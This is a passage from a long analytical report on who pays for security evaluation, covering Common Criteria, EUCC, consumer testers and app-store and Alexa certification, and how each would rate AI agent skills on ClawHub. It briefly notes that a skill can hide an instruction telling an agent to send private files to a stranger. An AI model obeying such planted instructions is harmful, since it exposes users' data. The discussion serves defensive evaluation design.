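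About 41% of the vulnerabilities were already public when the product received its certificate. Laboratories did not necessarily overlook all of these, because the vendor may have fixed a flaw in the certified version, or the flaw may lie outside the evaluation boundary. Outsiders often can't check, because the scheme doesn't publish the document containing the vendor's analysis of such flaws. But at least one product was first certified with three vulnerabilities that were already public, and its vendor issued an update to fix them three years later.

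Evaluations traditionally have a level from EAL1 to EAL7, with higher levels requiring more evidence and more thorough testing. Janovsky and colleagues tested whether products with higher levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They left out smart cards, whose makers seldom report flaws to the database. In the table, −1 would mean that stricter requirements always went with fewer or milder vulnerabilities, and 0 would mean there was no relationship.

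| Requirement | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |

Products certified at higher assurance levels had less severe vulnerabilities, but almost as many of them. Thorough evaluation may catch the worst flaws, but vendors who pay for a high level may also be better at security, and the products they submit may be simpler. The study compared only certified products, so it can't show how much safer certification makes a product or whether vendor payment makes evaluation worse.

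Even evaluations at high levels can miss a serious flaw. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a weakness in how Infineon chips generated encryption keys that let an attacker work out a private key from the matching public key. The affected chips had been certified at high levels, where evaluators are supposed to establish resistance to skilled attackers. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) found in *Chain of trust* that 77 other certified products referred to a single affected chip, directly or through other products, most likely because they reused its components.

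Estonia's national identity cards had the same flaw. A June 2017 memo to EU members named two affected products and a company that had built the chips into its own platform, but did not name Infineon. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were vulnerable until September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

ROCA is poor evidence that vendor payment corrupts laboratories. The certificate for the chip with 77 dependents came from Germany, which Anderson considers the hardest country to satisfy. Even a strict laboratory can miss an attack that nobody has thought of, no matter who pays for the evaluation.

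### Which failures come from payment

Patel's paper sorts recurring failures in Common Criteria evaluation into nine classes. It doesn't sort them by who pays, but its descriptions make it possible to ask which failures would persist if somebody else did. These are five of the nine:

| Failure | How it happens | Would a different payer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow search for vulnerabilities | The evaluator decides how deep to look, and the vendor chose the laboratory | Yes, although time would still be limited |
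| Boundary too narrow | The vendor or a consultant leaves out parts that customers rely on | Only if the payer also drew the boundary |
| Outdated certificate | The vendor changes the product after certification | No |
| Claims that don't fit the product | The vendor copies them from an earlier version | No |
| Unusable setup guide | Customers can't reproduce the tested settings | No |

The vendor's payment matters most in the search for vulnerabilities, where evaluators have the most discretion. Nobody can prescribe the steps for finding an unknown flaw as they can for a functional test, which also has a result that someone can check. A laboratory that wants to please its customer can therefore stop searching early without breaking any rule.

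How much of a product is evaluated depends partly on who pays. A vendor saves money by having less of its product evaluated, and the laboratory has little reason to object. But an independent payer who accepted the vendor's Security Target would get the same narrow evaluation, so who decides what to test matters as much as who pays.

A certificate covers only a fixed version of a product, which is a problem no matter who pays for the evaluation. When a vendor releases a security patch, customers must either install it and stop running the certified version, or keep the certified version with its known vulnerability. Patel describes fleets of certified devices in which some have been patched and the rest still match the certificate but are exposed to attack.

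Patel makes no claim about how common each failure is and draws on first-hand experience at only one laboratory, between 2019 and 2021. The paper therefore can't show what share of bad certificates could be prevented by changing who pays, but it suggests that this change alone probably wouldn't be enough.

### Standard tests and exact conformance

The best defence of vendor-paid evaluation is that laboratories have less freedom than the incentive condition assumes. The United States has gone furthest in limiting that freedom. Under the older system, a vendor could choose its own evaluation level and largely define what the laboratory would examine. Anderson and Fuloria cite Windows NT, whose evaluation covered only workstations without disks, which few customers used.

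The US scheme has since replaced levels with "exact conformance". Every product in a category must now meet exactly the requirements in the same Protection Profile. The profile comes with published test activities that evaluators must carry out for each requirement. For example, they offer a device one encryption method at a time and compare the methods it accepts with the vendor's list. If the vendor lists twelve and the device accepts nine, the vendor's claim is false, and a second laboratory would get the same result.

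Standard tests therefore raise d by making a wrong pass easier to expose, and they would raise it further if outsiders could see the results. Janovsky and colleagues note that laboratories usually keep their steps, tools and findings confidential, so nobody else can repeat the work. They recommend automating at least part of the testing and publishing the results.

Exact conformance makes evaluations shallower. Evaluators using these profiles assume an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. But governments and banks, which buy many certified products, often face more capable attackers.

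It also gives more power to whoever writes the profile. Industry groups write many profiles, with some input from governments and academics, and Anderson argues that outside Europe vendors have captured the process completely. One of Anderson's examples is a certified fax machine that does what people expect of a fax machine but doesn't encrypt faxes. An honest evaluation against such a profile can still tell buyers very little.

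GCHQ helped promote shared profiles of this kind, but by 2017 it had concluded that Common Criteria was neither necessary nor sufficient for security. The UK has since focused more on how companies develop and maintain their products. Its National Cyber Security Centre still accepts, in *Common Criteria*, that evaluating individual products can play a part.

### The European scheme in 2026

The European Union's new scheme, EUCC, keeps graded levels but adds more supervision. It went live on 27 February 2025, and France issued the first two certificates six weeks later, according to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*. National schemes in the EU stopped issuing new certificates at the start of March 2026, as atsec's *One Year of EUCC* reports.

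*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) requires every certification report to name the laboratory, and requires ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to publish the report. The regulation covers only products that vendors submit for certification, so it would not have ended the secrecy around the PIN-entry devices, which never went to a certification body. Vendors may not assess their own products. Certification bodies review the laboratories' work and issue the certificates. Those that issue certificates at the "high" level must be assessed at least every five years by peers from at least two other certification bodies in different countries.

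National authorities must also check at least 4% of certificates every year. If they chose at random, a certificate with the usual maximum life of five years would have about an 18% chance of being checked (1 − 0.96⁵). In the earlier example, an 18% risk of exposure would be enough to make honesty more profitable than dishonesty.

But the check is weaker than it looks from this number. When an authority picks a product, it can ask the original certification body for a further review. The laboratory that did the first evaluation then repeats the parts that new threats may have affected, and it may reuse its old results. The review can reveal that a product has become unsafe, but a laboratory that had been lenient would be judging its own work. A back-check by a different laboratory would be a better test, and an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, used independent checks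 of this kind. Under EUCC, an authority can bring in a different laboratory once it has found that a laboratory or certification body broke the rules. The authority can also investigate on its own.

EUCC has also changed who reviews the laboratories. Under the old national schemes, a government body usually did this, but private companies can now act as certification bodies. ENISA reports that one in Spain has issued a certificate at "substantial", the lower of the two levels. The atsec group, which has run laboratories for decades, now has its own certification body, authorized to issue certificates at the "high" level. That body has approved two of the group's own laboratories, in Sweden and Germany, and plans to work with both.

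Neither step breaks the rules, and the laboratories still need accreditation and authorisation in their own countries. However, the original safeguard against the conflict of interest was a reviewer who did not depend on the vendor's money. That safeguard is much weaker when one group owns both the laboratory and the certification body, so more depends on the national authorities and the peer assessments. Accreditation is also still uneven. European Accreditation called a workshop for April 2026 because national accreditation bodies needed to harmonise how they accredit laboratories for the scheme.

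EUCC also has rules for updates. A vendor must promise that the products it sells are "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory tested. As of January 2025, a vendor could have its patching procedure evaluated along with the product. It could then release a fix for a critical vulnerability at once, as long as it sent the patch to the laboratory within five working days. Other changes needed an impact analysis, and major changes needed a new evaluation.

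*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (European Commission, 2025) has since amended the rules on keeping certificates valid as products change and on certifying a series of similar products. In January 2026 the Commission also proposed a second Cybersecurity Act, which *EUCC* (Viou, 2026) describes as an attempt to speed up the adoption and maintenance of such schemes.

### What carries over to agent extensions

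Full evaluation is far too expensive for most extensions. At $100,000 each, evaluating the 67,453 skills on ClawHub in May 2026 would have cost about $6.7 billion. Evaluation would also be too slow. If a skill changed every week and its evaluation took six months, the certificate would be about 26 versions out of date when it was issued.

Tying a verdict to one exact version is much easier for software than for hardware, because a digital fingerprint shows whether any file has changed. ClawHub already runs its checks on the exact files that it will publish. But identical files don't guarantee identical behaviour. The skill money-radar, for example, fetched its financial advice from the vendor's website. An evaluated configuration for an extension would have to include the servers and web pages it relies on.

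EUCC's distinction between major and minor changes is less useful for skills. A firewall vendor can often show that a patch doesn't affect the security functions, but a single new sentence in a skill can be an instruction to send private files to a stranger. A rater would need to recheck every release, which is affordable only if software does most of the checking.

Exact conformance is better suited to rating skills. ClawHub's main test compares a skill with what users would reasonably expect from its description, which the vendor writes. A rater could instead apply one published set of tests to every skill that reads email, for example, and another to every skill that handles payments. Vendors could then no longer pass by disclosing a risk in their own words. Someone would have to write these tests, though, and the history of Protection Profiles is a reason not to let vendors control that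 work.

For vendors with many extensions, a rater could also evaluate how the vendor builds and releases software, and test only a sample of versions. Patel raises this idea for cloud services and other products that change constantly, but notes that no scheme has a workable way to do it yet.

A rater with many small customers may have more reason to be honest than a laboratory with a few large ones. Suppose a rater charges $100 per extension, and a reputation for leniency brings it 1,000 extra customers a year, so B in the incentive condition is $100,000. Ten of their extensions are malicious, the rater passes them all, and each independently has a 5% chance of being exposed. The chance that at least one is exposed is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If one exposure costs the rater $500,000, the expected loss is about $200,000, which is more than the rater gains from leniency. But cheap ratings can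 attract the worst vendors, as Anderson and Fuloria report of TRUSTe's badge for websites.

The calculation also assumes that one exposed mistake would cost the rater $500,000. Scanners for agent extensions miss so many bad skills that a rater caught passing one can plausibly blame an honest error. Customers can't tell leniency from honest error unless they know how often the rater normally misses bad extensions, so the rater may lose far less than $500,000.

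## When users pay: consumer testing organisations

A laboratory that evaluates a router under Common Criteria depends on the router's vendor for its income. Consumer testing organisations instead choose and buy products themselves and sell the results to prospective buyers. A vendor can't withdraw business from a tester it didn't hire, and it can't easily stop the tester from publishing a bad result, though some vendors have sued. If all of a tester's income came from readers, its gain from a lenient verdict (B in the incentive condition) would be close to zero. In practice, three of the best-known testers also take some money from vendors or retailers.

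Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit founded in 1936, has about 4.6 million members. Which? belongs to a British charity, the Consumers' Association, and has about 500,000 members. The German federal parliament set up Stiftung Warentest as a foundation in 1964.

### How they choose, buy and test products

Consumer Reports' staff decide what to test after studying the market and members' suggestions, according to its *Research & Testing*. At Which?, only researchers and editors choose, and *Our statement of editorial independence* says no company can influence them to test its products. Stiftung Warentest gives outsiders a formal role through an advisory council of six consumer representatives, six industry representatives and six independent experts. The council can suggest topics and, according to Stiftung Warentest, veto planned projects. Industry therefore has some influence over what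 the foundation tests, but holds a minority of the council's seats.

Consumer Reports sends staff or anonymous "secret shoppers" to buy the products at full price from ordinary shops, and it accepts no free samples. It buys paint and food in several parts of the country because these products can vary by region. Stiftung Warentest also buys anonymously, and uses trained mystery shoppers to test services. Which? says in *How we test* that it buys "almost every product" as any shopper would.

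When a tester buys a product anonymously, the vendor can't pick an unusually good sample, and the tester doesn't need the vendor's permission. In a Common Criteria evaluation, by contrast, the vendor submits the product and writes the setup guide.

Consumer Reports does much of its testing in its own 63 laboratories, using government and industry standards as well as tests its staff designed to reflect everyday use. Stiftung Warentest commissions independent laboratories and tells them which tests to run. It publishes verdicts from "very good" to "unsatisfactory" in magazines and on a website without advertising. Readers therefore see the failures too, whereas a product that fails a Common Criteria evaluation normally receives no certificate.

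Consumer Reports also invites about 3 million members a year to answer surveys about products they own, and uses the answers to predict how reliable those products will be. This works for washing machines because owners notice when one breaks. It would work less well for agent extensions, since a user might not know that an extension had stolen a password and so might report being satisfied with it.

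Buying an extension anonymously is cheaper than buying a washing machine, but harder to do properly. Anyone can download a skill for free, and a digital fingerprint shows whether the tester received the same files as everyone else. But if the skill contacts a server, the server's operator can identify the tester. To avoid this, the tester would need accounts and network addresses that look like an ordinary user's, and would need to keep using the skill for a while.

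### Where the money comes from

Consumer Reports' *Financial Statements* for the year to May 2023 contain its most recent detailed breakdown. The figures for Which? come from its *Annual Report and Financial Statements of the Consumers' Association* for the year to June 2025.

| Organisation | Users | Donations or public money | Vendors and retailers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | $191.9 million | $37.3 million | Up to $21.5 million |
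| Which? | About £60 million | £30,000 | Up to £21 million |
| Stiftung Warentest | Sales of magazines, books and online access | Federal funding and endowment | Licence fees for its seal |

The amounts in the last column are maximums. Consumer Reports' $21.5 million is mainly referral fees, but it also includes licence fees for its content, test data and "CR Recommended" mark. Some of the data buyers are regulators or researchers. The £21 million for Which? is all its income other than subscriptions. So vendors and retailers provided at most 9% of Consumer Reports' income and at most 25% of Which?'s.

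Consumer Reports' total revenue has changed little since then. Its *Financials* lists revenue of $244.4 million in the year to May 2025, including $208.3 million from sales of all kinds and $32.5 million from contributions. More than 500,000 people and organisations donated, according to its *Donors and Philanthropic Partners*. The organisation also had over $360 million in investments, so it could survive a bad year without asking vendors for help.

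Stiftung Warentest has had more help from the state. The federal government long paid it a yearly grant to replace the advertising income it refused, and also gave it endowment capital. Its magazines together sell about 470,000 copies, and its website has more than 140,000 paid subscriptions.

### How vendor money comes back in

Vendors want to advertise good results, and all three organisations now charge them to do so. Consumer Reports refused to allow this for decades. Companies could license its reviews for their own websites, but had to show the whole text, including criticisms of their product and praise for competitors. Retail Brew's *Why Consumer Reports lifted its decades-long ban on mentioning ratings in ads* (2024) describes how Consumer Reports began letting the makers of recommended products use a check-mark in advertisements, first in a 2020 pilot and then in a full launch in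 2021. Readers of these advertisements no longer see the criticisms. During the pilot, the licensing partner YGS charged $7,500 per model for six months' use on a manufacturer's own websites and unpaid social media.

The rules are meant to keep the fee from influencing the rating. A manufacturer can license the mark only after Consumer Reports has published a "Recommended" rating, as a spokesperson explained in Mouse Print's *Consumer Reports relaxes its non-commercialization policy* (2024). The mark applies to one model, and Consumer Reports (2021) promised to revoke a recommendation if the product became unsafe or underperformed. At Which?, a separate team sells the logos without the editorial staff's involvement. Which?'s *Principles for commercial partnerships* also commits it to ending a partnership if it can't get the partner to stop treating consumers badly.

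These rules make it hard for a vendor to buy a verdict, but testers still earn licence fees only from good verdicts. A tester that recommended half the kettles it tested instead of a fifth would have more potential customers for its logo. Even if editors never think about this, the managers who set their budgets might. Neither organisation's accounts show that it has lowered its standards.

Retailers also pay consumer testing organisations. Consumer Reports collects a fee from the car-buying service TrueCar when a member buys a car from one of its dealers, and Which? earns commission when readers follow some of its shopping links. Which? says this doesn't affect what it covers. A referral fee does not necessarily favour any brand, but an organisation earns no fee when it advises readers to buy nothing. The skill money-radar also earned commission through links, but in its case the links determined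 the advice.

Under the incentive condition, these sums still appear too small to make leniency profitable for Consumer Reports. At the pilot price, a year's licence for one model would bring in $15,000. If exposure of a corrupt recommendation cut revenue from readers by 1%, Consumer Reports would lose about $1.9 million, so honesty would be more profitable as long as the chance of exposure was above 0.8%. A Common Criteria laboratory has no comparable readership to lose.

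That protection weakens as vendors provide a larger share of income. Between 2023/24 and 2024/25, Which?'s non-subscription income rose from £18 million to £21 million while its total trading income stayed flat, so subscription income must have fallen by about £3 million. Which? presents the growth in non-subscription income as a success, which it is financially.

### The 2007 child-seat test

In January 2007, Consumer Reports published crash test results for 12 infant car seats. US law required these seats to pass only a frontal crash test at 30 mph. Consumer Reports hired an outside laboratory to find out how they would perform in the tougher crashes that the government used to rate new cars, at 35 mph from the front and about 38 mph from the side. It reported that most of the seats failed "disastrously". Some came off their bases, and in one test a dummy flew about 30 feet. Consumer Reports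 recommended only two of the seats and called for the recall of another.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car seats in the United States, examined the data and repeated the side tests at the intended speed. The seats stayed on their bases. The agency concluded that the laboratory had simulated a crash at more than 70 mph.

The laboratory reproduced the wrong speed. In the government's side test, a moving barrier hits a stationary car at about 38 mph. If the two weigh the same and stay together after the impact, the car gains half that speed, or 19 mph. The laboratory tested the seats on a sled that stands in for the car, so the sled should have gained roughly 19 mph, but it gained the full 38 mph. A real car would gain that much only if something of equal weight hit it at about 76 mph, with four times the energy of the intended crash.

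Consumer Reports withdrew the report two weeks after publishing it. It told readers what had gone wrong and said it would retest the seats. It also asked readers to suspend judgement on individual models and reminded them that any child seat is safer than none. It then had two outside experts investigate, and in March it published an account of the error, which it traced to misunderstandings between its staff and the laboratory.

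No vendor had paid for these tests, and Consumer Reports had no obvious financial reason to get them wrong. Independence removes one motive for leniency, but this error made the seats look worse than they were. Such errors can also do harm, and the regulator complained that the report had frightened parents and might have discouraged some from using car seats. A rater of agent extensions would make an equivalent mistake if it ran every skill with far more access than users normally grant, and so failed dozens of harmless skills.

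There is some evidence that buyers believed the retraction. In *Lessons from an "Oops" at Consumer Reports* (2011), Uri Simonsohn studied eBay auctions of used car seats. Buyers responded to the ratings when they came out and stopped responding once Consumer Reports withdrew them, even though it had no replacements yet. The auctions don't show whether buyers trusted the next ratings as much as before, but a tester that had defended its numbers until the regulator publicly disproved them would probably have lost more trust.

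The regulator could find the mistake because it had the data and could repeat the crashes. Repeating a test of an extension would cost much less than crash-testing a car seat, provided the rater published the exact files, settings and language model it used.

### The free-rider problem

A test result is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy. Suppose a test costs $5,000 and saves each of 10,000 users $2. The users gain $20,000, so the test is worth doing. But each of them can get the result from a friend, a news article or a chatbot without paying. If only one in ten pays $2, the tester collects $2,000 and can't afford the test. Economists call people who benefit without paying "free riders". Because of free riders, a market where users pay for testing will supply less testing than users would want.

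Consumer testers limit free riding by putting detailed ratings behind a paywall, but this may be getting harder. Consumer Reports' website lost more than 10% of its visits over 18 months, and at times nearly 30%, as AI-generated answers reduced the need to click through, according to What's New in Publishing's *Consumer Reports' Membership Model Shields Revenue as Traffic Declines*. Its membership fell by about 5% in the year to May 2025, and Which?'s fell by 4.1% in the year to June 2025. AI-generated answers don't explain all of these declines, since most of Consumer Reports' paying members are over 55 and it also competes with free reviews on YouTube, TikTok and Reddit.

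Testers can recover some of the income they lose to free riding from other sources. Donors and governments pay for results that everyone can use. Testers can also charge vendors a licence fee to display a seal, which spreads a good result to people who never subscribed. This helps explain why testers keep returning to vendor money.

Safety ratings of extensions are especially hard to sell. If a tester finds that a popular skill steals passwords, it can hardly tell only its subscribers. It would warn the marketplace, which would remove the skill and protect everyone, including non-subscribers. The tester's most valuable findings are therefore the hardest to charge for. Subscribers would mostly be paying for less serious findings, such as which of two calendar skills requests less access.

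### What it would cost to test popular skills

Downloads on ClawHub are concentrated in a small share of skills, so a tester could cover many downloads by testing only those skills. Xiong and Zhang counted 65,175 listings on 22 June 2026, with 62.3 million downloads in total. The table is based on an assumed cost of $5,000 for a careful test by people.

| Skills, by downloads | Number | Share of downloads | Cost to test once | Cost per past download |
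|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | About 650 | 21% | $3.25 million | $0.24 |
| Next 9% | About 5,870 | 26% | $29 million | $1.84 |
| Remaining 90% | About 58,660 | 53% | $293 million | $8.86 |

The assumed price is similar to what consumer testers spend per product. Consumer Reports expects to spend more than $30 million a year to test, rate and review over 10,000 products and services, or about $3,000 each. But it counts only about 2,300 as tested in its 2025 financial year, which would raise the figure to about $13,000 each. Which? spent £11.7 million on consumer research and tested 3,390 products, or roughly £3,500 each, though that budget also paid for other investigations.

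Testing the top 1% once would thus cost about a tenth of Consumer Reports' yearly testing budget, and testing the whole catalogue would cost more than the organisation's annual revenue.

Updates add much more to the bill. Consumer testers already struggle with them. Consumer Reports' senior director of testing has complained about software releases that mention fixed bugs without specifying which bugs or what else changed. For N skills, the first year costs

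N × (c + u × r)

where c is the cost of the first test, u is the number of updates per skill in the year and r is the cost of each retest. Xiong and Zhang found that 41% of listings had more than one version, but not how often the popular ones change. If each of the 650 skills had 12 updates a year, the total would depend mostly on r:

| Cost of each retest | First-year total |
|---|---|
| No retests | $3.25 million |
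| $1,000 | $11 million |
| $5,000 | $42 million |

For a retest to cost $1,000, software would have to find what had changed, and a person would have to examine only those changes. That is plausible for a skill's files, which a tester can compare line by line, but not for changes on a vendor's server, which the tester can't see.

Covering 21% of past downloads also doesn't mean preventing 21% of the harm. The counts are cumulative, so they include downloads by people who have since stopped using the skill. A tester who waits for a skill to reach the top 1% will test it only after many people have installed it. Attackers would also have a reason to keep their skills out of the top 1%. A tester could reserve part of its budget for new skills that are gaining downloads quickly and for a random sample of the rest, so that no vendor could be sure of avoiding a test.

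### Who would pay

Khalid El Khatib, Consumer Reports' marketing chief, told What's New in Publishing that members provide about 70% of its revenue. That is roughly $37 a year per member. At that price, the $11 million programme would need about 300,000 subscribers, or three-fifths of Which?'s membership, before spending anything to recruit them. Consumer Reports spent $56 million on promotion and marketing in the year to May 2025, more than half of what it spent on content.

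El Khatib says Consumer Reports is most valuable when people are making a decision they need to get right. Someone about to spend $30,000 on a car can easily see why $37 for advice is worthwhile, but someone installing a free skill isn't spending anything and may not think of it as a decision.

The benefit to an individual may also be too small to justify subscribing. Suppose a user installs 10 skills a year, 1 in 300 is malicious, and each malicious skill costs its victim $1,000 on average. The expected loss is about $33 a year. A rater that prevented 80% of that loss would save the user about $27, less than the subscription. Popular skills are probably safer than average, which would lower the saving. People who let an agent handle large sums or confidential files have more to lose, so they are more likely to subscribe, but there may not be 300,000 of them.

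Companies that deploy agents have a stronger reason to pay. If 200 companies shared the $11 million equally, each would pay $55,000. With the same assumed losses, a company would break even at about 2,100 employees using agents. It would need far fewer if a stolen company password costs more than $1,000, as it easily could. Testing the same 650 skills separately at each company would be wasteful.

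Companies could also reduce the bill by allowing only tested versions and updating every three months. Four $1,000 retests a year instead of 12 would cut the first-year total from $11 million to about $5.9 million. But like owners of certified routers, they would sometimes have to choose between a tested version and one with an urgent security fix.

A pool doesn't remove the free-rider problem, since each company would still prefer the others to pay. The organisers could collect pledges that take effect only once enough companies have signed, so that nobody pays for an unfinished programme. They could also give members benefits that outsiders don't get, such as full test reports or a say in which types of skill to test first, while publishing warnings about dangerous skills to everyone at once. But a company that cares only about those warnings could still stay out.

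Some of the richest potential members also publish extensions themselves, so a company pool could bring vendor money back in. Consumer testers' rules suggest that the pool's staff could limit vendor influence by choosing individual skills without consulting members, installing them through ordinary accounts and not showing any member the verdict on its own product before publication. A cap on each member's contribution would make it easier for the pool to publish a bad result about a member and survive if that member left. The pool would still naturally test what companies use, so skills that mainly attract private users, such as trading assistants, might go untested unless a donor or government paid for the testing.

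## When the marketplace or a security company pays: app stores and extension registries

Consumer Reports members pay to find out which products to avoid, but people who install an app or an agent extension usually pay nothing for its safety check, because the marketplace does the check or gets a security company to do it. These raters don't need vendors' fees or readers' subscriptions, but they have their own commercial interests.

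A marketplace loses customers if its products harm them. In most countries surveyed, 50% to 62% of iPhone users said security and privacy were an important part of their decision to buy, according to internal Apple surveys disclosed in Epic v. Apple, an antitrust case brought by the maker of Fortnite. But Apple also takes a commission, normally 30%, on digital goods sold in apps, and it gains from having a large catalogue and approving developers' apps quickly.

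These interests conflict most over products that are bad but profitable. If an app tricks people into paying $1 million a year for subscriptions, a 30% commission earns the store $300,000, which is a large B in the incentive condition. A free skill that steals passwords earns no commission, so a marketplace has no reason to knowingly approve it, though it may still spend too little on detecting it.

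Suppose 1 skill in 300 is malicious and each malicious skill costs its victims $50,000 in total. A human review that catches 80% of them saves users about $133 per submission (50,000 × 0.8 ÷ 300). If the marketplace loses only a tenth as much as its users do, the same review saves it about $13. A $30 review would be well worth it for users, but the marketplace would lose money on it.

### How Apple and Google review apps

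Apple's software scans apps for known malware, compares new apps with existing ones and flags suspicious changes in updates. A human reviewer checks that each app does what its description promises and requests only reasonable access, so a tic-tac-toe game that requests camera access may fail review. The iPhone's operating system also blocks each app from data the user hasn't allowed it to use. Skills often lack this protection because they can use all of the agent's access, so a reviewer's mistake can do more damage.

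Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244, or 23%, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Many of these rejections had little to do with safety. About 1.35 million cited Apple's "performance" rules, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished apps, and about 151,000 cited its "safety" rules. Apple counts privacy separately, and its *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) lists more than 443,000 submissions rejected for privacy violations and over 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features.

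Apple also removed 166,899 apps from the store, including 90,608 for fraud and 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps. Apple reviews every app before publication, so its reviewers had approved all of the fraudulent ones, which amount to one for every 24 apps now in the store. That ratio isn't an error rate, because Apple may have approved some of these apps years earlier and others may have been harmless when they were approved. Nearly 59,000 of the apps that Apple removed in 2025 had changed after approval.

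For comparison, MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021) gives figures for earlier years from documents in the Epic trial.

| | 2017–2019, yearly average | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | About 5 million | 9.1 million |
| Rejected | 1.7 million | 2.1 million |
| Share rejected | 33–35% | 23% |

The rejection rate may be lower because developers now submit better apps or more routine updates, or because Apple has become more lenient. The rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, or how often Apple rejects good apps or approves bad ones.

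The trial also showed how little time reviewers have. According to testimony reported by 9to5Mac, more than 500 people reviewed about 100,000 apps a week, or about 200 apps each, which allows 12 minutes per app in a 40-hour week. The 2025 total averages 175,000 submissions a week, so Apple would need about 875 reviewers to give each one the same time. Apple's 2025 figures don't include the number of reviewers. Its software may have made them faster, but Apple's former head of app review put the error rate at around 15% in 2015, when the volume was much lower.

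Reviewing skills at the same pace, 12 minutes each, would be surprisingly cheap. People could read all 67,453 skills in ClawHub's May snapshot in about 13,500 hours, a year's work for seven people. At $50 an hour, this would cost about $675,000, not counting reviews of updates. In 12 minutes, a reviewer may notice that a skill tells users to paste a scrambled command into the terminal, but can't find out what a skill's server does over several weeks.

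Apple also runs a cheaper, fully automated scan, called notarization, for Mac apps distributed outside its store. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, testified that 110 instances of malware got past it in 2020. That suggests scanning alone isn't enough, but Federighi was defending human review in a lawsuit, and Apple didn't collect comparable malware data for iPhones.

Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app in its Play store and keeps checking apps after publication. Its human reviewers use generative AI to find complex malicious patterns faster. In 2025, Google stopped more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data. The figures for earlier years in this table come from Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*.

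| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps blocked before publication | 2.28 million | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |
| Developer accounts banned | 333,000 | 158,000 | 80,000 |

Google told reporters that its defences now deter people from trying to publish bad apps, according to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*. This is plausible, since Google now verifies developers' identities. But Google has also given developers more checks to run before they submit an app, which would reduce the number of blocked apps even if no attackers were deterred. Fewer blocked apps could also mean that more bad apps are getting through. Google published neither the number of submissions nor an estimate of the bad apps it missed. It could also have presented a rise in blocked apps as a success.

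Both companies also publicise the dangers of getting apps elsewhere. Google says it identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside its store in 2025, and Apple says it detected and blocked 28,000 illegitimate apps on pirate storefronts. These dangers may well be real, but each company earns more when people stay in its own store.

### What happened with Alexa skills

Amazon's catalogue of skills for its voice assistant, Alexa, is the closest precedent for today's extension marketplaces. An Alexa skill is a voice app that anyone can publish once Amazon has certified it. Its code usually runs on a server the developer controls, so in this respect it is more like an MCP server than a folder of instructions.

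Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), collected 90,194 different skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries and tested the certification process by submitting their own. They opened developer accounts in the names of well-known companies, and Amazon published their skills under the names Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings. Amazon's customer review pages linked the false developer names to the real companies' products. Amazon objected only to "Philips", as a possible trademark infringement. The researchers concluded that Amazon relied on individual employees to notice false names, and that only one employee had noticed.

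They also built a skill that asked users for their phone numbers in conversation. Amazon requires skills to request permission before taking a phone number from a user's account, but it certified this skill without a permission request, even though the skill used Amazon's own data type for phone numbers. Another of their skills, a trip planner, began asking for phone numbers only after Amazon had approved it.

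These loopholes mattered in practice. The researchers used store descriptions to pick out 358 skills that seemed to ask for a name, email address, phone number or location without using the permission system. When they tried the skills, 166 asked for such information aloud, and 99 of those had no privacy policy. Some of the requests were probably harmless, such as a weather skill asking for a city.

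Amazon's certification process included a check that a skill's privacy policy link worked, but a working link doesn't show that the policy is accurate. Among skills that requested permission to use personal data, 23.3% had policies that didn't fully cover that data. *SkillVet* (2021) used a different method to analyse more than 199,000 skills and reports that 43% did not fully disclose their data practices. Of the problems its researchers found and reported, 13% were later resolved.

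In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues tested certification more directly. Between April 2019 and July 2020, they submitted hundreds of voice apps designed to break Amazon's or Google's rules, such as by including hate speech or asking children for their full names. They warned listeners before the most harmful content and removed the violations once the apps had passed.

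| Marketplace and category | Submitted | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google Assistant, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google Assistant, children | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Amazon certified 193 of the 234 Alexa skills on the first attempt. The researchers got the other 41 certified by resubmitting them, usually after delaying the forbidden content until a user had opened the skill several times. At one point they submitted 20 skills, each breaking a different rule, from a single account in ten minutes, and Amazon approved all 20 the same day.

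Amazon's testers seem to have heard no more than two or three responses from each skill. They also relied heavily on a form in which developers declared whether a skill collected personal data. The researchers could see that the tester of one children's skill, whether a person or a program, had typed in full names when asked and then certified the skill anyway. After the researchers reported their findings, Amazon replied that it had added more checks.

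Google was much stricter, especially about children's apps, so a marketplace could do better than Amazon did. In July 2020 Google had 114 apps for children, and Amazon had 3,401. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Google's stricter certification may be one reason for the difference. It was probably not the only one, because Google also limited each developer account to 12 apps, and Alexa was the more popular assistant.

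Lax vetting didn't lead to widespread attacks on Alexa users. Lentzsch and colleagues looked for skills that imitated the names of others and found no substantial malicious abuse. Most of the imitations came from developers copying their own skills to get more users. Attackers may have had little to gain, because an Alexa skill received only a user's words and whatever data the user had shared. By contrast, an agent may have access to passwords, files and a terminal, and attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub within its first few months.

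Amazon didn't always fix a bad Alexa skill after someone reported it. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) mentions a skill called "Praise Me", which researchers had reported for asking users for personal data. More than two years later, it was still asking for the data, and its privacy-policy link led to a pornographic site.

### When the marketplace requires an outside laboratory

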